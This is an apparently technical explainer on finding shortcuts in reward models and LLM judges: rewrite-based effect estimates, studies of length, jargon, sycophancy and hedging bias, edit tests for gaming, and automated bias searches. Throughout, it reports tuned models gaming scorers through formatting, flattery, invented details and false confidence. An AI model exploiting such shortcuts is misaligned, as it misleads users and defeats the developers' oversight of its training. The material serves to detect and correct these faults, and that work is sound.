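A controlled pair is two responses to the same prompt, edited to differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. A program can make some edits without changing any other words, such as removing bold type, swapping the order of two options or putting "I'm not entirely sure, but" in front of a sentence. Flattery, jargon and vagueness affect the wording of the whole answer, so the developer has to ask a language model to rewrite it, and the model will change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever feature it is told to change. If the scorer penalizes typos, the correction raises the score and the developer attributes the increase to the wrong feature.

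RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, removes this error by rewriting twice. The quantity that it estimates is the average treatment effect, which is the expected change in score when an answer gains the feature and everything else stays fixed:

effect = E[R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without it)]

A hypothetical scorer adds 0.5 for a bulleted list and 0.3 for clean spelling. A prose answer with typos scores 1.0, and the same answer as a list with the same typos scores 1.5. A rewriter converts each answer to the other form, correcting the typos as it does so, and then converts the result back.

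| | Original is prose | Original is a list |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with typos | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| First rewrite, to the other form | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Second rewrite, back to the original form | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| List minus prose, using the original and the first rewrite | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| List minus prose, using the two rewrites | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite overstates the value of a list in one column and understates it in the other. The errors would cancel if half the originals were prose and half were lists, but if 90% were prose, the estimate would be 0.74. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true value of 0.5 in both columns, because both rewrites have clean spelling.

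Reber and colleagues prove that, under two main assumptions, the average over many answers is unbiased and its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The assumptions are that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions that show the method can work, not as a guarantee that it always does.

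The assumption about direction looks weakest for length. A rewriter asked to lengthen an answer may add a fact, then cut it when asked to shorten the answer again. Only the long version contains the fact, so the second rewrite does not cancel its effect on the score, and the developer mistakes that effect for a preference for length. The assumption about addition fails if, for example, a scorer rewards headings only in well-spelled text. RATE would then measure the effect of headings in the rewriter's well-spelled text, which may differ from their effect in the original answers.

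A developer can check for accidental changes by comparing the scores of the originals with those of the double rewrites, which should match if the rewriter changed nothing else. When Reber and colleagues flipped the sentiment of dialogue answers and then flipped it back, the distribution of scores shifted. Such a shift shows that the rewriter made accidental changes but not whether they cancel out, so a developer should also compare the length, facts and spelling of the two rewrites directly.

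The effect of adding a feature can differ from the effect of removing it, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two separately. In a test for gaming, adding headings to answers that lack them gives an estimate of how much a model could gain by adopting headings, and removing headings from answers that have them gives an estimate of how much of its current score depends on them.

### What edits have revealed about reward models and judges

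In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewrites to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They prepared 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared to classical techniques. For vagueness they used technical questions about language processing, where a vague reply is clearly a fault. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference collection, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human verdict.

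They report two measures for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the scorer's choice differs from the human majority's

Averaged over the features, the scorers preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and went against the human majority in 39.4%. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their miscalibration was above 50% and they agreed with people no more often than random choice would.

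Neither a model's preference for structured answers nor its miscalibration, meaning how often it disagrees with people, is enough alone. Preference models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but that doesn't by itself show a serious bias, because people liked the structured versions about as much and the reward models' miscalibration was only about 15%. That low figure is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because two judges who each picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, would disagree on only 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or 19%, of pairs.

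Sycophancy shows the opposite pattern. The reward models preferred the flattering version about as often as people did, but the models and the people favoured different flattering answers. As a result, miscalibration was about 41% for the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues later retrained. The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

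Some of the 39.4% may reflect noise in the human verdicts rather than bad scoring. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, as the researchers did in Stiennon's summarisation study, and every pair is equally hard, then two separate panels of three would still disagree on about 13%. Edited pairs may be harder to judge, and if raters agreed on only 60% of them, the two panels would disagree on about 30%. Raters could also declare a tie, but the formula counts the human verdict as 1 only when the majority prefers the exaggerated version. On a tied pair, a scorer that picks that version therefore counts as wrong, and a scorer that picks the other counts as right. With 100 judged pairs, a rate near 50% for one feature and one model has a margin of error of about 10 points.

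An edit can change more than the shortcut it is meant to test. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the short answer lists benefits of exercise for the heart, muscles and stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, which a reader might well want to know. Asking people to judge the same pair partly protects against this, since raters should also prefer an edit that adds useful facts. A developer who reports skew alone, without human judgements, lacks that protection.

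Skew also ignores the size of the preference. A scorer that favours jargon by 0.01 points in every pair has a skew of 100%, and so does one that favours it by 2 points. But by the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted preference for jargon is about 50% for the first scorer and 88% for the second. The average score difference that RATE estimates is therefore more useful for a tuning run, and skew can show whether a few extreme pairs are producing it.

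#### Using questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with a correct answer, so they did not need raters. To test for length bias, they prepared three solutions to each of a set of grade-school maths problems: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordy correct one (477 words). A scorer with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise but usually chose it when it was wordy, which is the classic length bias. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such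 efforts can overcorrect. A test for length should therefore look for an effect in either direction, since a model tuned against a scorer that penalises length could gain by leaving out steps that readers need.

Their test for false confidence puts a hedge in front of the answer. They argue that a scorer able to do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five reward models instead preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. In the earlier village bridge example, a flat "1874" would score higher with such a model than an honest admission of doubt, even if the date were wrong.

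They also let each reward model choose among answers labelled low, medium or high confidence and checked whether it preferred higher confidence on the questions it got right. The best of the five reached a rank correlation of only 0.35. Moving the correct option among positions A to D also shifted the models' choices by 2% to 28%.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly unaided, then added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message. Ideally, a model would agree with every right suggestion and no wrong ones.

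| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B has the best result when the user is right and nearly the worst when the user is wrong, so a test with only correct suggestions would have ranked it first. When Fein and colleagues removed the part of the models' internal activity that tracked agreement, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing something else, such as agreement with right ones. The same kind of correction worked for length, hedging and, in some models, answer order. This suggests that agreement overlaps with signals that the reward models also use for legitimate judgements.

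Edits to the prompt can expose other faults. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that small changes to the opening of a prompt shifted reward models' preferences, including by race and gender. A tuned model can't control how users introduce themselves, but it could learn to answer them differently if the reward model's preferences depend on the introduction.

The fifth bias that Fein and colleagues report is a preference for the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Because this test did not edit the answers, it is open to the same objection as the length correlations, since an answer that is typical of a strong model may also be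 a better answer.

Most of this evidence concerns short exchanges. Bharadwaj and colleagues used single questions in English, and Fein and colleagues largely used tasks with checkable answers. The two studies also use "sycophancy" to mean different things. One adds flattery to the answer, and the other tests whether the scorer favors agreement with a mistaken user, so a developer concerned about both needs both edits.

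Repairing one shortcut is a reason to rerun all the tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements on jargon and vagueness, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did, and the retraining pushed them too far against them. A tuned model may also switch from a shortcut that no longer raises its score to one that still does.

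### Editing the tuned model's own answers

A scorer may give too much credit for headings without the tuned model learning to exploit it. A developer can find out whether a particular model depends on a shortcut by editing that model's own answers. Akter and colleagues do this in their Evaluator Stress Test, which they used alongside the correlation alarm described in the previous section.

The test makes ten variants of each answer. Five format edits turn paragraphs into bullets, remove headers or change other markup, while keeping the number of tokens within 5%. Five content edits paraphrase the answer or extract its key information, while keeping the layout. The judge scores every variant, and each sensitivity is the original score minus the average score of the edited versions:

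Δ_format = s(y) − average s(y after a format edit)

Δ_content = s(y) − average s(y after a content edit)

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If an answer scores 1.5, and format edits lower the average to 1.1 while content edits lower it to 1.4, then G is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Akter and colleagues used validation data to set the threshold at 0.6, so the test would flag this answer as gaming.

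A format edit that garbles the answer would rightly lower the score, so a program checks that each edit preserves the meaning. A sentence-comparison model must rate the two versions' similarity above 0.85, and a language-inference model must find that each implies the other with a probability above 0.7. Summaries must also keep more than 80% of the key names. About 94% of format edits and 92% of content edits passed, and human reviewers judged 87% of a sample of edits equivalent to the originals. The false-positive rate was 6.2% with edits that passed and 18.3% with format edits that failed. Stricter limits raised precision to 80.1% but lowered recall to 71.3%.

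These checks require content edits to leave the meaning unchanged, but Δ_content is supposed to measure how the score responds to a change in quality. A sound judge's score should barely change after a faithful paraphrase, so Δ_content will be near zero and G near 1, even if format has only a small effect. With a format effect of 0.05 points and a content effect of 0.01, G is 0.83, and the test flags the answer. A content edit that removed a key fact or inserted an error would give a better comparison.

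Akter and colleagues tested the method on four tasks (summarisation, instruction following, safety refusals and long answers with citations), with two model sizes, two tuning methods and two judges. Three raters labelled each of the 1,200 instances. The paper's headline results are the early warning described earlier, a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%.

The precision and recall are for three detectors combined: the edit test, the correlation alarm and a check for answers that are right for invalid reasons. The edit test accounts for the four-point gain in F1 mentioned in the previous section. At the reported gaming rate of about 17%, roughly 200 of the 1,200 instances are real cases, so the margin of error on recall is about 6 points. The four-point gain could still be real, because the combination was tested on the same cases with and without the edit test, but it is small for ten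 extra edits per answer. If only 5% of a model's answers were gaming the judge, precision would drop to about 40% at the reported recall and false-positive rate.

The format edits also mainly detect gaming that depends on format. Used alone, the edit test caught 76% of that gaming but only 12% of sycophantic agreement and 14% of confident fabrication. Turning bullets into paragraphs leaves the praise and the invented facts in place. To catch flattery this way, a developer would need edits that remove the flattery.

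#### Problems in the reported figures

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither sensitivity is negative. Their case study of format exploitation has a format sensitivity of +0.31 and a content sensitivity of −0.12, which gives G = 0.31 / 0.19, or about 1.6. If the format sensitivity were +0.10 and the content sensitivity were still −0.12, G would be −5, and a rule that flags high values would pass an answer whose score clearly depends on format. In the case study, taking absolute values would give 0.72, and setting negative values to zero would give 1. Both exceed the threshold, but the two fixes would classify other answers differently, so another team can't reproduce the detector from the formula alone.

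The headline precision and recall match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, not the average across them. In the table that breaks the results down by task and judge, the "overall" row has a precision of 0.742, a recall of 0.786 and an F1 score of 0.763, exactly the same as the row for summarisation with the GPT-4 judge. The plain average of the eight rows is about 0.72 for precision and 0.76 for recall. Other tables in the paper give overall figures of 0.717 and 0.752, which are close to that average and more believable. The abstract uses the higher pair, though the difference is small.

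If the 1,200 instances were spread evenly over the full grid of 32 conditions, each condition would have about 37, of which around seven would be gaming. With seven real cases, recall can be 5/7 (71.4%) or 6/7 (85.7%) but not the reported 78.6%. The labels may have been spread unevenly, or the figures may be averages over repeated runs, but without such an explanation the three-digit values suggest more precision than the data can support. Another table lists AUROCs of 0.534 for a length-only detector and 0.734 for the edit test. The same two values are reported elsewhere as F1 scores for the length-only detector and the full combination. AUROC and F1 measure different things, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

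The reported early warnings came at checkpoints 3 and 4, but the paper's protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration, when no alarm can fire. If checkpoints later in that phase helped set the threshold, the alarms used data that a developer would not yet have had. The protocol also specifies a sliding window of 50 checkpoints, but the runs had only ten. The warning is based on the correlation between the judge and people, which a developer can compute only with fresh human labels, although Akter and colleagues say the system needs none after calibration.

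Their results from ordinary reinforcement learning, a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 labelled episodes from games and simulated robots, are not evidence that the edit test works. The same three researchers had already reported these figures, for the same number of episodes, in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). That paper credited them to six detectors, which look for signs such as abnormal reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions and tampering with the reward code. None of the six edits an output and scores it again. The later paper describes these detectors in its appendix, but its abstract credits the result to the Evaluator Stress Test.

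Editing a model's answers may still be a useful test, and the finding that format edits catch format gaming but miss flattery is expected from the design. But a developer shouldn't plan a release process around a recall of 79% or a warning three checkpoints ahead until another team has reproduced both results from released data.

#### A simpler calculation

A developer can get much of the benefit without the ratio by measuring how much of the *rise* in score depends on the suspected feature. If that feature is formatting, the developer strips it from copies of the starting model's and the tuned model's answers, then scores the original and stripped answers from both models. The figures below are invented.

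| | As written | Formatting removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tuned model | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Rise during tuning | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Tuning raised the score by 1.0 for the responses as written but by only 0.4 with the formatting removed, so 0.6 of the rise depends on formatting. The calculation still works when a difference is negative, which means that the plain version scored higher. Including the starting model also keeps the developer from attributing to tuning any formatting that was already there.

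The 0.6 may include real improvement as well as gaming, because a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow. To separate the two, the developer has to have people compare the tuned model's answers with and without their formatting. If the average difference of 0.7 held for every pair, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people prefer the formatted version 67% of the time. A human rate of 65% would suggest that the scorer's reward for formatting roughly matches readers' preference for it, while a rate of 50% would mean that the scorer is rewarding something readers don't value.

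## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

A developer can test for known shortcuts by stripping out headings, cutting praise and restoring hedges, but these tests reveal nothing about features that aren't on the list. Tuning can still reinforce those features, because it makes high-scoring text more probable whether or not anyone has identified what raised the score. The list also grows slowly, because someone has to think of a possible shortcut before testing for it. Fein and colleagues could report that answer order shifts reward models' choices only because they had thought to change the order.

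A developer's list of known shortcuts will almost always leave out the ones that would surprise the developer, so it is worth automating the search for others. A language model can read many scored answers and suggest features that might explain the scores. A program can then test each suggestion with controlled pairs.

### How the search works

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built such a search and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. For each candidate attribute A, they measure two quantities:

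R(A) = average of [reward of the response with A − reward of the response without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the response with A

They count an attribute A as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favours the attribute and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not.

1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and workplace emails. A language model writes user prompts for each topic, six other models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
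2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that separate the high scorers from the low. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores first, so the model looks for features of apparently bad answers. This nudges it towards features that look undesirable but score well. Each topic starts with 64 attributes.
3. A rewriting model adds each attribute to a sample of answers and changes as little else as it can. The reward model scores the results, which gives R(A), and the program drops up to 40% of the attributes, starting with the lowest.
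4. The judge compares the remaining pairs, which gives J(A), and the program drops up to 30% of these attributes, starting with the highest. The judge comes second because its calls are the main expense.
5. The program keeps the 16 attributes closest to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. An attribute with R = 0.8 and J = 0.3 is off the frontier if another has R = 1 and J = 0.1. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
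6. After five rounds, up to ten attributes per topic remain, and the researchers test survivors on fresh data with three different rewriting models.

The fresh data matter because the search tries 320 attributes per topic, or 6,400 in all. Even if none of them affected the reward, about 64 would pass a test at the 1% level by luck. Using three rewriters guards against a different error, in which one rewriter makes an accidental change that raises the score. An attribute passes if results from at least two rewriters support it. To test this, Wang and colleagues take the second-smallest of the three p-values, double it, and multiply by 17 because 17 candidates reached the final test. With p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4, the result is 0.0068, which is below their threshold of 0.01 even though the third rewriter's p-value is not significant.

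### What it found in one reward model

The 17 candidates came from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of them passed the test for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows seven candidates, with results for the three rewriters in the order GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Attribute | Topic | Rise in reward | Judge's win rate | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Politics | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Both |
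| Uncited quotation from an official | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Both |
| Brief clarifications in brackets | AI consciousness | 2.16, 1.47, 1.54 | 36%, 39%, 26% | Both |
| Advice to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | Both |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | Both |
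| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | Reward only |
| Long bullets or paragraphs | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | Judge only |

The triple-space example is the best argument for searching. The search found this attribute by starting with a much vaguer one, "typographical errors", and narrowing it over successive rounds of variation. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1.2-point rise in reward predicts that people would prefer the triple-spaced answer 77% of the time, but the judge preferred it 2% of the time.

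Wang and colleagues then tried triple spacing on all 20 topics, and the effect reversed on some of them. It raised the reward by 2.37 for conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about AI consciousness, but lowered it by 2.34 for science explanations and 3.68 for workplace emails. The unweighted average change over the 20 topics was only 0.07. Even a developer who thought of testing triple spacing would probably have found no effect on an even mix of these prompts, so searching topic by topic was as important as automating the proposals.

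The invented quotations suggested that the scorer rewards made-up details more generally. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper printed a correction, and the original answer admits that it can't say. The edited answer adds an editor-in-chief called Jane Doe, who says "That's false." In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had rewriters add invented details to answers without changing their length, their tone or whether they refused. The reward rose by 2.52 on average, but the edited answers won only 15.6% of the judge's comparisons. A model tuned against this scorer could raise its reward by making things up, at least on questions about events that never happened.

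"Hope this helps!" did not qualify as a bias because the judge had no preference for or against it. It is still a shortcut, because a rise of 0.92 predicts a 72% preference for it, compared with the judge's 50%. A developer looking for gaming should therefore keep candidates with a high R(A) and a J(A) near 0.5, even though a strict reading of Wang's definition would exclude them.

#### How far the edits can be trusted

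In the last row of the table, the result depends heavily on the rewriter. Longer bullets raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5-mini made the edit and by 0.27 when Claude Haiku did. Over the whole final test, the changes in reward from any two rewriters correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53, so one rewriter's results account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's. Wang and colleagues nevertheless regard this as considerable agreement.

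Using three rewriters also doesn't remove errors that they all share. Wang and colleagues compare the original answer with a single rewrite, so any incidental improvement that every rewriter makes counts towards R(A). The double rewrite described in the previous section would remove much of this error. The original answers also sometimes had the attribute already, and adding it again would change little, making its effect look smaller. For example, affirming the user's vigilance was one of the ten biases that passed, but about a third of the sampled answers on conspiracy theories already did so.

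The description of a shortcut may be wrong even when the effect is real. In one example, a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert, and the original answer is a five-word refusal. The edited version adds a 24-word sentence on the mistakes that get people caught. Edits of this kind raised the reward by 1.87 and 1.57 with two rewriters and by 0.12 with the third. The reward model may give higher scores to tips on avoiding detection, or to any refusal that says something more. A control edit that added a harmless sentence of the same length would distinguish the two explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a description may be a special case of a more general bias, and they recommend inspecting the attributes and edited pairs at the end.

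### Does the repeated variation help?

A simpler search would propose many attributes at once and keep the best. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches with the total held at 320 candidates per topic: five rounds with four variations of each survivor, three rounds with eight, or a single round. To score a search, they reward both strength and variety:

score = sum over attributes of R(A) × (1 − similarity to the closest stronger attribute)

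Suppose a search finds two attributes with R values of 2.0 and 1.5. The second adds only 0.15 to the score if their descriptions have a similarity of 0.9, but 1.2 if the similarity is 0.2.

Five rounds worked best, followed by three and then one. But each configuration ran only once, and only six topics yielded attributes that passed the filters, so Wang and colleagues say firm conclusions would need more runs.

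A second experiment gives a better reason to expect that repetition helps. To learn what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model. They used the same model in both roles, but when an answer contained a chosen attribute, they raised its score in one role and lowered it by the same amount in the other. The attributes were an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They also added random noise to imitate other influences on the score.

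The first step of the search often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It worked best when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the attribute, and it could not propose one that none of them had. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces and "Hope this helps!", each appeared in almost none of the sampled answers, so the first step was very unlikely to have suggested them. The search found at least the triple spaces through variation.

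At high noise, the scores contain almost no information about the right attribute, so the language model's success there probably comes from prior knowledge of reward models. Headers, lists and "Sure" are among the first things anyone would guess. The experiment therefore shows that the search is unlikely to miss an obvious and widespread bias, but a bias nobody has written about could be much harder to find. Each condition also had only ten trials.

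### Searching LLM judges for errors

When the scorer is an LLM judge, its explanations of its choices can also reveal shortcuts. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses them to search for biases in seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The search starts from seven known biases. A larger "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of them, and the judge picks a winner and gives its reasons. When the judge picks wrongly, the program prompts it to elaborate on its mistaken reasoning, and the teacher identifies the bias behind the result. Adding the elaboration step raised the number of biases found from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

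To validate a candidate bias, the teacher adds it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge then makes more errors than on the original pairs, the program accepts the bias and uses it in the next round. The main advantage of this test over Wang's method is that it doesn't need a second judge or human raters to decide which answer is better. But it restricts validation to subjects with right answers, such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge, where flattery or tone may matter less than in ordinary conversation.

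The search found between 14 and 48 biases per judge, and adding them raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. But the program accepts any increase, and Lai and colleagues describe no significance test, so an attribute with no effect would pass nearly half the time. For Qwen3-8B, the program accepted "moral licensing" after the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three answers out of 620. The error rate on the unedited pairs also varied between 36.6% and 37.1% between rounds, so this increase could be noise. Twelve of the other 13 biases for this judge raised the error rate by 3.8 to 10.1 points, which is harder to dismiss.

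The count of 14 biases also overstates their variety. The list includes length, elaboration, explanation and information, as well as both "educational bias" and "educational value bias". Most of these could be one preference for answers that contain more material. To test whether length explained the errors, Lai and colleagues cut the edited answers back to roughly their original length, this time using a different set of answer pairs, RewardBench.

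| Judge | Original error rate | With added biases | With added biases, then cut to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

Cutting the answers removed about nine-tenths of the increase. Because some of it remains, they correctly conclude that the increase is not merely a matter of length. But the cuts may also have removed the biased material, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to length alone.

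Their evidence that the biases transfer to other judges is more useful. They added ten biases found in the smallest judge to the JudgeBench pairs and kept the versions that a 32-billion-parameter model judged wrongly in both answer orders. People then removed pairs whose two answers agreed, leaving 1,178. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original benchmark to 74.7% on this set, and four other models' rates rose by 8.5 to 30.1 points. Part of the rise comes from selecting pairs that one strong model had already judged wrongly. Even so, a developer could run the compute-heavy search on a small judge and then test the findings on the judge used in tuning.

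### Training a model to explain the scores

Wang's search has to start again for every reward model and every topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to read two answers scored by a particular reward model and explain why one scored higher. This explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o, then proposes several of its own for each of 4,000 answer pairs. A program tests each explanation with two edits. It adds the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a round of DPO, and the rest become the rejected ones.

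One of their examples compares two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. The first works through several steps and reaches 24, and the second gives only the number 4. The reward model scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the second answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the explanation from the first lowered its score by 3.6.

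On 300 new pairs, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Training on the reward model's feedback helped, but most explanations still failed at least one test. Any change in the expected direction counts as a pass, however small. Edits with random effects would pass each test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time, so one passing explanation is only modest evidence.

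To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results into six mechanisms:

- padding the answer with restatements
- using more formal or technical language
- repeating the user's details back
- broadening the scope beyond the question
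- sounding more decisive
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

The last can look like good practice. In their example, an answer that predicts about 70% accuracy gains a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" in that estimate, which nothing in the question supports. A developer who tests only for missing hedges would overlook this false precision.

The search was less open-ended than it appears, because the prompt for generating explanations mentions length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts, and the training data include examples built around known ones. At least three of the six mechanisms closely match items in the prompt. The sample was also small. If the reward model agreed with people on three-quarters of the 50 pairs, only about a dozen disagreements were left to learn from. He and colleagues call the labels human preferences,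 but the labels in UltraFeedback, their main training dataset, come from AI feedback.

When people and the reward model disagree on a pair, the feature also may not be the cause. Suppose people prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one with numbered steps, and the reward model prefers the long one. "Uses numbered steps" could pass every test and count as a bias, although people rejected the answer for its error and may like numbered steps. Asking people to compare the edited pair, as in the previous section, would avoid this mistake.

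He and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the mechanisms matter. They wrote new training pairs in which the worse answer displayed one of the mechanisms, then retrained the reward model on them. RM-Mistral's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to shortcuts, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the mechanisms account for only 2.5 points of the gain. On a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, they account for 4.4 points. For Skywork-V2-1.7B, a stronger model, the advantage over ordinary data was less than half a point on both benchmarks.

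| | Wang and colleagues | Lai and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they searched | One reward model | Seven LLM judges | One reward model in detail, two more for retraining |
| Where candidates come from | Answers sorted by reward | The judge's explanations of its errors | A trained explainer's account of scored pairs |
| Test of a candidate | Raises the reward but loses the judge's comparisons | Causes more errors on questions with known answers | Moves the score in both directions, where the reward model disagrees with the label |
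| Allowance for chance | Three rewriters and a corrected 1% threshold | None described | None described for individual biases |
| Result | 10 of 17 candidates passed | 14 to 48 biases per judge | Six biases |

Wang's ten biases are the best supported of these, because the other two searches could easily have accepted attributes with little or no effect. A fourth approach, from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), also needs no hand-written list of attributes. It uses the reward model as its own adversary to expose failures.

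### What the searches can miss

Wang's method finds disagreements between a reward model and a judge, so it can't find a shortcut that works on both. This is a serious gap for flattery, because the LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested usually preferred the sycophantic version, although people showed no such preference. With a judge like that, flattery would have a J(A) far above 0.5, and the search would tend to treat it as a genuine improvement and discard it.

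The judge can also make the opposite mistake. It preferred answers about conspiracy theories that didn't advise seeing a mental health professional. Some readers would surely find such advice patronising, but others might find it kind. A developer needs about 90 human comparisons per candidate to distinguish a true human preference of 35% from indifference, so checking all 17 candidates would take about 1,500. That would remove false alarms but wouldn't recover attributes the judge had already discarded, so the developer should also have people check the attributes with the highest R(A), whatever the judge preferred.

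People still make several of the choices that determine what a search can find. Wang and colleagues wrote the 20 topics by hand, and they would have missed a bias that appears only outside those topics, in legal questions for example. They also searched only the Skywork-V2 family, because of the cost of the judge.

A developer can roughly estimate what share of the unknown biases a search has found with a method ecologists use to count animals. Measuring the share directly would require a complete list of the biases, which no experiment can provide. Instead, the developer runs two searches with different language models and topics, and counts the findings they share. If one search finds 10 biases, the other finds 8, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, of which the two searches together have found 14. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Searches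 that use language models trained on similar text will tend to find the same shortcuts and miss the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

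## Auditing the preference data

A reward model learns many of its shortcuts from the comparisons it trains on, so a developer can look for them in that data before training. If raters chose the response with more headings in 65% of pairs, a reward model fitted to those choices will probably reward headings. A developer who finds this early can relabel or rebalance the data before training, instead of having to retrain both the reward model and the language model after tuning. Auditing the data matters most for DPO, which trains the language model directly on the raters' choices and so leaves no separate reward model to test.

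The data can also record information that the scorer and the tuned model don't, such as who made each choice, how long each choice took and which model wrote each response.

### Predicting choices from a list of features

The simplest audit asks which features of a response predict that raters will choose it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the better of two responses. They took 15,000 pairs from the part of the dataset about helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on about two dozen features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own views. Each comparison became a number φ, which is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. A logistic regression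 then predicted the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in scores. The regression estimates the weights α. If agreement with the user has a weight of 0.24 and the responses differ in nothing else, the agreeing response wins σ(0.24), or 56%, of the time. The same weight has less effect on a lopsided pair. If A's other features already give it an 80% chance of winning, agreeing with the user raises that only to about 84%.

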